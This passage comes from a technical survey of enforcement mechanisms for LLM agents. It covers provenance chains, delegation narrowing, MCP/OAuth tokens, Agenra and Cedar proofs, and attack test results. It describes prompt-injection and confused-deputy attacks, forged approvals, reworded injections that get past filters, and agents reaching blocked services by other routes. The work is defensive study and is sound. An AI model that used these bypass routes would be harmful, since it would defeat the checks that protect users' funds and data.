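Their theorem is that if all seven conditions hold, every protected effect has a complete chain of evidence back to the root grant, even when an attacker controls the model and everything it reads. The proof is by induction over the versions of the request, from the first, E₀, to the last, Eₙ. Condition 1 ties E₀ to the grant. Conditions 2 to 4 ensure that if Eᵢ has a justified history, so does Eᵢ₊₁, because each security field is either the same, more restricted or changed with evidence. Eₙ therefore has a justified history too. Condition 5 ties the permit to Eₙ, and condition 6 means that the sink carries out Eₙ under a current, unspent permit. Condition 7 rules out effects that bypass these checks.

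The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two requests with the same digest. It covers an abstract model, and nobody has proved that the 1,523 lines of Python at the system's core match that model. The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions, so it is most useful as a checklist. A reviewer applying it to the alias example would find that condition 3 fails even though condition 5 holds.

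### 3,460 scenarios and no language model

Zheng and Yang tested CONTINUITY without a language model. Their software generated the malicious requests directly, so a model's refusal could not be the reason an attack failed. The 3,460 scenarios consisted of 2,560 attacks, 700 harmless tasks and 200 ambiguous tasks in which an untrusted field had no release. The attacks covered 32 kinds of fault, including altered arguments, expired releases and routes that bypassed the sink. Each kind appeared in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variants per setting.

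They compared CONTINUITY with six incomplete configurations:

| Configuration | Attacks with a harmful effect | Ambiguous tasks referred for review |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 100% | 0% |
| Policy gateway | 96.9% | 0% |
| Policy gateway that also checks provenance | 84.4% | 100% |
| Permit for the exact request | 81.3% | 0% |
| Policy gateway and exact permit | 65.6% | 100% |
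| CONTINUITY | 0% | 100% |

Every configuration completed all the harmless tasks, 300 of which needed a typed release. Every harmless task included an alias lookup, so CONTINUITY didn't get its result by forbidding changes. The combination of gateway and permit failed so often because nothing connected the request the gateway approved to the one the permit covered.

The suite tests whether the software enforces the rules its designers wrote. The percentages depend on which faults Zheng and Yang included, so they are not estimates of how often real attacks would succeed. For every configuration, the number of failed fault-setting combinations is a multiple of four, which suggests that the setting made no difference and that the suite amounts to about 32 distinct tests. The incomplete configurations are simplified examples, not existing products.

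Zheng and Yang also removed CONTINUITY's checks one at a time, using one attack for each of the 128 combinations:

| Check removed | Combinations that became vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Field provenance | 24 |
| Component contracts | 24 |
| Complete mediation | 24 |
| Authentication of the root | 16 |
| Typed releases | 12 |
| Transformation witnesses | 8 |
| Replay protection | 8 |
| Any one of nine narrower checks, such as revocation | 4 |
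| The rule that authority can't grow | 0 |

The zero doesn't mean that authority can safely grow, only that other checks caught the same attacks.

Verifying a chain took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the whole process, including the receipts and the final permit, took 7.17 milliseconds. These times exclude networks, model calls and durable storage, and storage was the slow part in BSC-R's tests. The records take up about 12 kilobytes for three steps and 49 kilobytes for twenty. A real deployment would also need trusted code for every kind of change an adapter makes, such as currency conversion, but the prototype handles only aliases.

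### Narrowing authority between agents

When one agent hands work to another, the second may have more rights than the first. Suppose the clerk is allowed to pay only one supplier, and the clerk's agent sends requests to a payment agent that can pay all of them. If injected text gets the clerk's agent to request payment of another supplier's invoice, the request would pass a check of only the payment agent's rights. The payment agent would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

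Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, proposes that authority should only ever narrow along a chain of requests. If Cᵢ is the set of operations on objects that step i may carry out, every handoff must satisfy:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Each step must also come with proof that the previous step caused it. Each step's set can then contain only permissions in C₀, the authority behind the original request. The clerk's request never included the right to pay the other supplier, so the payment agent can't use its own right to do so on the clerk's behalf.

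C₀ contains the actions the clerk may cause, which can include actions the clerk may not take directly. The payment agent can therefore use its own bank access to pay a permitted invoice. It can also write to its own log, because doing so starts a separate chain under the agent's own authority.

Gallo proves that no system can have all three of these properties:

- Permission checks ignore which request caused an action.
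- Agents can hold authority of their own as well as authority from requests.
- Nobody can turn an agent into a confused deputy.

If the payment agent may pay every supplier and the permission check ignores the request's origin, the clerk's request gets the same result as the finance director's. Removing the agent's own authority would solve the problem, but Gallo considers that impractical for most services. The remaining option is to include the request's origin in permission checks.

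The paper leaves open how a step would prove its link to the previous one. It covers only linear chains, whereas agents often split a task among several others and combine the results. A misled agent might label an action caused by a request as its own housekeeping, which would exempt the action from the limit. When a handoff translates "pay invoice 42" into the bank's terms, an overly broad translation can widen authority without breaking the formal rule. CONTINUITY's witnesses provide evidence for one such translation, the alias lookup.

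### Signed calls and combined policies

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a working system with a similar rule. Every agent and tool has its own key pair and signs each call together with an identifier for the policy that governs it. The receiver checks the signature, retrieves the policies and decides for itself whether to allow the call, rather than relying on the caller's check. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a company in this field.

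When several policies apply, an action needs permission from all of them, a ban in any one is final, and the strictest limit applies. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent gets only the rights that it already has and that the first one grants. If the clerk's agent passes on a limit of $5,000 and the payment agent's own limit is $3,000, the limit is $3,000. Session identifiers and sequence numbers connect each call to the earlier ones, which partly addresses the link between steps that Gallo leaves open.

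The rule that a missing policy adds no restrictions is risky, because if someone forgot to attach the finance department's policy, payments that it bans could go through.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that, across 174 test cases, the system blocked every attack and no legitimate operations. The cases contain only 18 explicit variants of 11 attack patterns, repeated across different agent frameworks. Checking a local call took less than a millisecond, unless the builder added a language model as an extra check.

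The guarantees assume that attackers can't tamper with the checking code, the key registry or the policy store. Signed calls alone also don't solve the alias problem. A compromised adapter with a valid key can sign a payment to the attacker's account, and the receiver will refuse it only if its policy restricts which accounts the agent may pay.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured how far narrowing a token's permissions limits the damage a compromised agent can do. They work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent with a copy of the main agent's token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With a token limited to its own subtask, it could perform an average of 1.5. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's setup, but adding more tools to the environment wouldn't increase the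 second figure. A stolen token still worked for an attacker who could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to.

### A compromised validator with the signing key

Signed tokens protect a chain only while the signing keys stay secret. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker has a key. In the system tested, a supervisor passes a task to a researcher, which gathers information and passes it to a validator, which approves or rejects the action. An executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records. Before acting, the executor checks a signed, single-use token for the task, then looks up the action in a separate policy.

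To simulate a compromise, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and signed the tokens with the real key. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with different checks at the executor:

| Executor's checks | Unsafe actions that ran |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 |
| Token only | 24 of 24 |
| Policy only | 0 of 24 |
| Token and policy | 0 of 24 |

The token check stopped nothing because the tokens were genuine. Tokens would still have been useful against an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test that case.

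The policy in these runs used the same labels that the researchers used for scoring, so it was certain to refuse every unsafe action. The researchers then combined the token check with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources, and again no unsafe action ran. They wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with their labels on all 60 tasks.

This is good evidence for having the executor itself check the policy, as the receivers in Authenticated Workflows do. The policy has to come from a source the validator can't change. It also has to be more specific than the handwritten list, which considered only the type of action and the resources involved. A similar list for invoices could block payments to unregistered accounts, but it would let a compromised validator approve the wrong amount for a registered supplier.

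Another test kept the real validator and planted a forged approval in a document. No unsafe action ran, even without the executor's checks, because the validator's model did not accept the claim. But the validator also rejected 49.1% of the legitimate tasks when the executor's checks were on. Adding a model that first removed the forged approvals reduced this to 7.4%. The forgeries were conspicuous, so either model might have missed subtler ones.

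### What MCP and OAuth carry in late 2026

Companies are more likely to connect agents through existing standards than through a research prototype. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth, a widely used standard in which an authorization server issues a token that an application presents with each request. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, makes authorization optional. A client that uses it must name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. This binding of tokens to servers works only when the authorization server supports it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

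The token lists scopes, such as `files:write`, and works for many requests. A scope for paying invoices would allow payment to the attacker's account as well as the supplier's, so the server has to check the account separately. If an agent needs another scope during a task, its software requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so the token's authority can grow during a long task.

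MCP servers also must not pass a client's token on to other services. This prevents one kind of misuse, but it means that a server that pays invoices through a bank needs its own credentials there. The bank can see the server's authority but not the clerk's limits, which creates the conditions for a confused deputy. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six authorization changes in the July revision and describes none as fundamentally new. They mainly help clients identify the right authorization server and keep long tasks running.

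Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension lets a company decide centrally which servers its employees' agents may use. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains that the company's identity provider signs a short-lived statement that a particular user may reach a particular server through a particular client. This statement ties the clerk to a server but not to an invoice. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the extension as stable, but the OAuth grant it relies on, with Parecki as lead author, was still a working group draft in 2026.

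For delegation between agents, OAuth has a standard called Token Exchange, whose `act` field lists who acted. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, point out that this field doesn't record the limits applied at each handoff and that the delegating agent doesn't sign it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that earlier actors in the list are only informational. Several proposals would fill the gap. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, the authorization server checks that each agent passes on no more than it received, and both the delegating agent and the server sign the handoff:

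| Binding | MCP, July 2026 | Liu and colleagues' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Token to one server | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to an object or amount | Only as far as the server's scopes distinguish them | Through a policy, such as "items under $50" |
| Narrower authority at each handoff | No | Yes |
| Signature from the delegating agent | No | Yes |
| Evidence for a rewritten field | No | Not in the delegation record |

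Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve and check the path of a delegation. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) proposes a format that lets a recipient check the narrowing offline. All of these are individual drafts, which other documents can replace at any time and which expire after six months unless renewed. The delegation draft from Liu and colleagues is due to expire on 8 December 2026. The OAuth working group's July session included talks on use cases and gaps in agent authorization (IETF, 2026), but builders can't yet rely on a finished standard for narrowing.

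Zheng and Yang suggest that CONTINUITY's receipts and witnesses could travel alongside an MCP call in a separate envelope, but they haven't built this. Many servers don't use the protection MCP already offers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication. The survey team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

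## Proving and testing the enforcement components

A mistake in the component that refuses wrong requests can undo everything built around it. Before trusting the component that guards the clerk's payments, a reviewer has to answer four questions:

1. Is the policy logic correct?
2. Does the running code match the model that someone verified?
3. Is the code that someone reviewed the code that is running?
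4. Can anything reach the bank without going through the check?

The policy logic, the installed version and the agent's other routes of access each need their own evidence. A proof about the policy logic doesn't help if an administrator installed an older version, and neither a proof nor the right version helps if the agent can log in to the bank's website directly.

### Agenra's policy language

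*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for agents and an enforcement core written in Lean, the proof checker used for the results on commit-time authorization. Lean is also a programming language, so developers can write a program in it, prove theorems about that program and then run it.

An Agenra policy for invoice 42 might look like this, leaving out the declarations of data sources and labels:

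```
tool Lookup { effects: [ directory.lookup("supplier") ], authoritative: [account] }
tool Pay    { arguments: [payee, amount], effects: [ payment.send(payee) ] }

contract pay_invoice_42 {
  resolve supplier: Lookup() -> account
  user: [ directory.lookup("supplier"),
          payment.send(@supplier) { args: [payee, amount],
                                    where: { amount: in(4200) } } ]
  application: same
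}
```

The name `@supplier` is an empty slot when the task begins. Only the `account` field of a successful `Lookup()` can fill it, so an account number in an email can't, even if the sender claims to be the supplier directory. If a later lookup returns a different account, Agenra disables the slot for the rest of the task.

Each permission works once unless the policy sets a higher quota. The contract has two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and a call needs permission from both. A policy can also require a particular argument to come from a particular tool. Agenra calls this requirement an origin rule.

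When the agent proposes a payment, Python code looks up the stored values and sends the call to the Lean core. The core checks the labels, the origins, the payee and the remaining quota. If everything passes, the core spends the quota, and Python calls the payment tool only after that. A failed payment doesn't restore the quota, so the agent can't try again after a timeout.

### When a wider permission breaks a task

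Quotas make policies harder to revise safely. Suppose a task has two single-use permissions. The first lets the agent delete file B, and the second lets it delete file A. The agent can delete A and then B.

If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves none for B, because Agenra charges each call to the first permission that fits. The agent can also now delete A twice, using a different permission each time. The change only added a right, but it broke a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one.

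A better rule for matching deletions to permissions can't always avoid this. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, the software has to count the deletion of A against one of them before the next request, which could be for B or C.

Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check whether a revision keeps every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. If P and A are the old user and application lists, and P′ and A′ are the new ones, the condition is:

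Allowed(P, A) ⊆ Allowed(P′, A′)

Listing all the sequences would take too long, so Agenra compares the old and new usage counters instead. Python code generates a candidate relation between them, and Lean checks that for every call the old counters allow, the new counters have a matching charge that preserves the relation. If the relation holds at the start and after each charge, it holds for sequences of any length.

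The researchers wrote 51 policy revisions to test the check, which certified all 21 that preserved the old tasks and none of the 30 that didn't. Because these weren't real policy changes, the result doesn't show how often real ones break old tasks. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, if a task sends a report, raising the sending quota from one to two preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent send the report twice.

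### What Agenra proves and what it assumes

Agenra's other main results concern individual calls:

| What the proofs establish | What they assume |
|---|---|
| Both permission lists cover every allowed effect, and no permission exceeds its quota | Tools do only what their declarations list |
| An argument with an origin rule came from the required tool | That tool works correctly, and the records of its inputs are complete |
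| Nothing sent as public derives from confidential data, except through a trusted release step | The original labels are right, and the release step removes the secrets |
| Each approval covers one exact call, and the core spends it before the tool runs | Approvals are genuine, and every call passes through the core |

Some of the Lean proofs cover the functions that make live decisions, while others cover separate models of those functions. Shivakumar and colleagues also assume that the Lean compiler works correctly, as does the Python code that translates policies, passes messages and calls the tools. The theorems would all still hold if that Python code sent the bank a different amount from the one Lean had checked.

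Two of their tests show how a correct core can enforce the wrong thing. In one, they registered a batch tool with only some of its effects, and the monitor allowed a deletion that the registration didn't mention. In the other, they replayed calls from trials with live agents, and the original policy allowed five messages whose text came from the wrong tool. A simpler handwritten guard refused all five. Adding an origin rule fixed this, but an agent can still pass an attacker's text through the approved cleaning tool and send the result, unless the policy has another origin rule for that tool's input.

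A model can also differ from the product it describes. Agenra certified a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a quota of free messages from five to ten. Dyad refunds the quota when a message fails and resets it after a time, but the model omits both behaviors, so the certificate covers only successful messages within one period.

For changes that the certificates don't cover, Agenra searches all sequences of calls up to a chosen length, whereas CaMeLoT checks one proposed plan. In the report task, Agenra's search grew from 66,575 states in 0.8 seconds with six events to 12.3 million states in 154 seconds with eight.

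### Cedar's proofs and random tests

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two rules for invoice payments could look like this:

```cedar
permit(principal, action == Action::"PayInvoice", resource)
when { principal in resource.payers };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"PayInvoice", resource)
when { context.payee != resource.supplierAccount };
```

Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024) modeled the language in Lean and proved both properties. They also proved that the order of the rules doesn't matter, that evaluation always finishes, and that rules Cedar's validator accepts never cause a type error.

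The validator matters because Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error. If someone misspelled `supplierAccount` in the `forbid` rule and skipped validation, Cedar would drop the rule and allow the payment to the attacker's account.

A separate Rust program makes Cedar's live decisions. It has about 15,700 lines of production code, compared with 1,700 in the Lean model. The team runs both programs on millions of randomly generated policies, requests and data records and compares the answers. Each of these tests runs for six hours a day. Random testing found 21 bugs in various parts of Cedar, including six from a test of the parser, which has no Lean model. Work on the proofs found four more bugs in the validator.

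Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean code itself, as Agenra does, but decided against it because few developers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and its compiler produces C code that is hard to debug. Speed was apparently not a reason, since the Lean authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds in their tests and the Rust one took 10.

| | Agenra | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Program that decides live requests | Compiled Lean code | Rust engine |
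| Link from the proofs to that program | Some proofs cover the live functions directly | Random tests compare it with the proved model |
| Memory of earlier calls | Quotas, spent approvals and looked-up accounts | None, so the application must supply it |
| Check on a policy change | Whether old sequences of calls still work | Which single requests gain or lose permission |

Cedar has the more mature engine for a rule such as "pay only registered suppliers". For "pay once", a builder has to count payments outside Cedar, in code that Cedar's proofs don't cover.

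### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* announced a service that applies Cedar rules to agents' tool calls. A gateway blocks each call unless a rule allows it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always block.

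The service translates rules into logical formulas to look for mistakes. It can detect a refund rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" and so could never allow a refund. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, the new version allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked, even though the change, a condition added to an exception, looks like a restriction.

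The analysis software can contain mistakes too. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that small errors in the translation to formulas can silently make an analysis wrong and are hard to find by testing. SymCert is a Lean framework for building such analyses with proofs.

These tools check the rules for consistency, but they can't show whether a rule matches what the company wanted. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that writes Cedar policies with a language model and verifies each one against a plan that a person has approved. The system's policies matched the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. In the completed runs, every mismatch came from the plan.

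The inputs to a rule also need checking. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, but the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows that a rule can also compare a guardrail service's risk score with a threshold. If a model produces that score, the decision is only as reliable as the model, even though the comparison itself is deterministic.

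### Signed manifests and transparency logs

A correct component can still receive an altered request or call a tool that someone has replaced. Signed manifests guard against both, though "manifest" has two meanings in this field.

In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026), a manifest describes one tool request. It contains the fields the user can see, details such as the tool and its permitted scope, and a timestamp. Software writes the manifest in canonical form, checks it against the policy and signs it. Another check verifies the signature before the tool runs. If any check fails, the request stops.

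The system then adds each accepted manifest to a transparency log. The log computes a digest of every entry, then combines the digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, covers the whole log. Changing an old entry changes the root, so an auditor who saved an earlier root can detect the change. This makes the record of a bad payment hard to erase unnoticed, although the log can't stop the payment itself.

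Jamshidi and colleagues report that the system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed and policy-violating manifests. Fixed rules should reject all of them, so this is a weak result, and a reviewer would want to examine every invalid manifest that the system accepted. The design also assumes that the verification server is honest and that nobody has stolen the signing key.

### Tool sets and hardware attestation

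*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) uses a manifest that lists the name, version, code digest and permissions of every tool an agent has. The agent's certificate contains a digest of the whole manifest. Before granting access, a verifier recomputes the digest from the agent's current tools. If an agent certified for writing and testing code added a web browser, it would lose its access until someone approved the new set of tools.

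For closed-source tools, the manifest contains only a digest of the public description. A supplier could change how such a tool works without changing its name, version or interface, and the digest would stay the same.

Hardware attestation can show which program is running on a server, which neither kind of manifest does. A processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area for running code, computes and signs a digest of the code loaded there, using a key held in the hardware. A remote verifier can then compare that digest with the digest of the version the reviewers approved.

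The comparison identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct. A server running Agenra with the incomplete report policy would pass attestation on every request and still send the five messages. The processor must also measure the policy file, or an administrator could load different rules into an approved engine. Zhou similarly argues that an agent whose code passes attestation is still dangerous if it can quietly acquire new tools.

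### Closing other routes to the sink

Agenra's proofs assume that every relevant call passes through the core, and AWS's guarantee covers only traffic that goes through its gateway. A builder has to ensure this routing with ordinary security measures.

The most useful measure is to give the payment credential only to the executor, much as OBPE keeps credentials behind its proxy. The agent's machine should hold no bank password, API key, logged-in browser session or forgotten token like the one at PocketOS. The bank would then reject even a correctly formed payment order from the agent.

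Network isolation adds a second barrier in case someone has left a credential behind. The agent's machine can connect only to the gateway and, where supported, the bank accepts payment orders only from the executor's address. Restricting credentials still helps if the agent finds a way through the network, as OpenAI's agents did through a package download service. The reviewer therefore has to examine every service that the agent can still reach.

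The enforcement component also needs protection from the agent. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit shares a process trust boundary with the agents it governs. Agenra's Python interface similarly can't contain an agent that runs arbitrary Python code in the same process. Running the executor as a separate service under its own account avoids this problem.

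Zou and colleagues add that a check on a tool's arguments doesn't control what the tool does next. A command to run a project's tests may look harmless, but the tests can start another program that opens a network connection. They propose also enforcing permissions on system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system. They offer a design argument for this, but the problem applies to any agent that can run commands.

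### A test procedure for invoice 42

Proofs rest on assumptions about the surrounding system, so a reviewer also needs to test the installed system. With a bank's test environment, the procedure could be:

| Test | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged control | Sends the approved request | One payment of $4,200 |
| Harmless change | Adds a comment to invoice 42, then sends the request | One payment |
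| Changed field | Changes the payee, amount, currency, version or principal, one at a time | No payment |
| Swapped object | Keeps the request's text but makes a name in it refer to another account | No payment |
| Revocation | Withdraws the manager's approval before the payment commits | No payment |
| Replay | Sends the paid request again, then seeks a second grant from the same approval | No second payment |
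| Alternate path | Tries the bank's website, a batch file and a direct API call from the agent's machine | No payment |

Each test except the replay test needs a fresh grant. Otherwise the executor may refuse a changed payee only because an earlier test already used the nonce, which would leave the payee check untested. The tester should compare the reason for each refusal with the expected one, and check the bank's records as well as the executor's reply.

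It also helps to switch off one check at a time in the test environment. If the attack still fails, another check is stopping it or the test is faulty. Shivakumar and colleagues did this with the report task, where removing the origin rule, widening the recipient or removing the approval each led to a reproducible violation.

The revocation test should run at several points, including between the executor's last check and the write. Changing one field at a time can miss errors that appear only when two fields change, so the tester should also change some pairs together, such as currency and amount.

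### Reporting refusals with completed payments

An executor that refuses everything passes every attack test in the table and fails only the unchanged control and the harmless change. A test report should therefore give both the number of invalid actions that ran and the number of valid actions that ran, each with the number attempted.

Agenra's search applies this rule automatically. It reports a policy as safe up to a given number of events only if it finds no violation and at least one useful result. If it finds no violation and no useful result, it reports "vacuous". With all six tools in the report task, the search reported "vacuous" at four and five events, because delivering the report took six. A search that checked only for violations would have reported the policy as safe at those lengths, even though the report couldn't be delivered.

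Utility scores from live agents are too indirect to replace these controls. In one set of Shivakumar and colleagues' trials, attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and Agenra reduced this to none. But Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 attacked tasks with or without Agenra, so the attacks had disrupted the agent in ways unrelated to Agenra.

### What zero failures can show

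Suppose that each attack has the same unknown probability p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with that result, set this probability equal to a small number α and solve for p:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If none of 2,000 attacks succeeds, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the attack success rate is 0.18% (α = 0.025). The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.15% (α = 0.05). Under either bound, the system could still let through 15 in every 10,000 attacks.

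SecureClaw recorded no successful attacks in 2,000 attempts on Agent Security Bench, but those attempts were 400 cases, each tried in five styles. If the five versions of a case tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 400 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the attack success rate rises to about 0.9%. That bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

Zhou uses the same formula to bound how far a substituted model could differ from the declared one after passing n replay checks.

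The calculation doesn't work for repeated tests of fixed rules. If an executor refuses a changed payee once, it will refuse the same request in the same state 2,000 times, so the extra 1,999 runs add almost no evidence. CONTINUITY's thousands of scenarios may therefore amount to only about 32 distinct tests. A report on such a component should list the distinct conditions it tested and give no percentage for the remaining risk.

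Repeating a test is still worthwhile when something varies between runs. A withdrawal may arrive before or after a payment commits, depending on timing, so running the revocation test thousands of times may expose a rare failure. Random inputs, like those in Cedar's tests, also provide new evidence with each run.

### Attacks adapted to the defense

The bound is also little help in assessing an attacker who learns from failure, such as the model that rewrites injections in AutoDojo. That model gets only six rounds per target and no information about which defense is installed.

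The effect of rewording an attack depended on what the defense examined. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues found that rewording raised the attack success rate against the filter DataFilter from 12.6% to 33.4%. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's plan but also uses a language model to judge instructions, the rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL and ROPE track where values come from, so rewording can't get past them if their policies are correct.

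The defenses often reduced the number of tasks completed. PIGuard and ProtectAI, another filter, reduced it by a quarter to a half on every model. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall but caused the largest reduction on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points, though rewritten attacks still succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini.

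A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defense. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense.

### Privilege left over

A reviewer can test a defense without depending on the agent's behavior by presenting it with calls that the agent never made. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. It replays a task's reference solution up to some point, gives the defense a possible next call and records whether the defense allows it.

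In one task, the agent has to raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. Ajar tries that call and others the task doesn't need, such as setting the rent to 0.01 or redirecting another payment to an attacker. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing their policies, Progent and AC4A allowed the correct amount and all three wrong amounts Ajar tried, while CaMeL blocked all four, including the correct one.

The main score, over-privilege leakage, is the share of unnecessary calls that the defense allows, weighted by harm. Reading the wrong file counts 1, while an irreversible transfer to someone else counts 27. These are the results with Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the policies:

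| Defense | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Optional calls refused | Change in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 8.8% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 41.5% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 22.7% | 0 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 30.9% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 1.3% to 2.5% of a smaller set | −3.4 points |

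Optional calls are those that a task may reasonably make but doesn't need at that point. Progent and AC4A leaked almost the same amount, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A, a difference that measuring leakage alone would not have shown.

For comparison, a list that checked only tool names leaked 35.5%. A list of exact arguments, taken from the benchmark's answers, leaked 0.2% and allowed 91% of the required calls. Builders don't have such answers in advance, but the gap shows how much a more precise policy could reduce leakage while still allowing most of the required calls.

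A model made the decisions or wrote the policies for all five defenses, so the scores don't measure rules that a person has written and reviewed. The scores also vary between runs. Three identical runs of AC4A leaked 11.1%, 13.6% and 9.6%, which is enough to change its place in the table. Sharma and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of individual calls, because one mistake in a policy can affect every call in a task. The intervals of the first four defenses in the table overlap, so the order of those four isn't reliable.

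AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels for needed and unneeded calls, and the remaining labels come from fixed rules. The study also can't show that reducing leakage stops more attacks, because the benchmark's standard attack failed even against the undefended agent.

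## Checking that the object and the permission are the ones the user meant

Suppose the clerk tells the agent, "Pay the supplier's invoice." The accounting system has two unpaid invoices from that supplier, invoice 42 for $4,200 and invoice 45 for $4,600. The clerk means invoice 42, but the agent proposes paying invoice 45 and the manager approves. The payment then passes the same checks that a payment of invoice 42 would:

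| Check | Why it passes for either invoice |
|---|---|
| Permission | The clerk may pay any approved invoice from this supplier |
| Label | The amount and the account come from the trusted accounting system |
| Request digest | The request that runs is the one the manager approved |
| Grant | The manager's approval is genuine, current and unspent |

No component has a record of which invoice the clerk meant, so none can detect the mistake. In the four AgentDojo attacks that SecureClaw let through, the error was also present before the first check. This kind of mistake can occur when the agent looks up the object, when someone turns a request into permissions, or when a person approves an action.

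### Right tool, wrong record

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" at a company with more than one Alex. The models always chose the right tool, but when they had to act without asking, they acted on the wrong person, document or event in 24% to 26% of runs. The errors clustered in a few kinds of task, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents that acted directly failed every calendar task that depended on picking the right event by its time, but never confused two versions of a document.

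Suresh Babu and Indukuri then added a gate that scores each candidate record. It allows the action only if the best score s₁ is above a threshold τ and leads the second-best score s₂ by a margin δ:

s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ

In the experiment, the models applied this rule through prompts, without a separately calibrated score. The gate eliminated actions on the wrong record, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.0% to 31.7%. The agent held back in the other 68.3% of runs. Only 8.3% of runs involved a request with no single right answer, so in 60% of runs the agent held back even though the correct record was identifiable. A real user could have answered its questions, so these figures measure interruptions more than lost work.

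Exact names remove much of the ambiguity about which object the user meant. In a 20-case test in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), GPT-5 mini resolved all five exact references correctly but only five of seven ambiguous ones. It also resolved "comp data" to salary data when the user meant compensation bands.

### What the lookup returns

An agent can't ask about a second invoice if the search hides it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested this by giving agents an irreversible task, such as cancelling a reservation, when two records fitted the description equally well. The table shows how often agents acted without asking:

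| What the search returned | Earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were careful whenever the search result showed a second record, but when it didn't, they acted almost every time.

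The researchers also modified a customer service benchmark so that a second customer had the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. They compared four lookups with 13 earlier models, placing the second customer before the real one in half of the runs and after in the other half:

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
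| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with house numbers masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No match until the user gives the right street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

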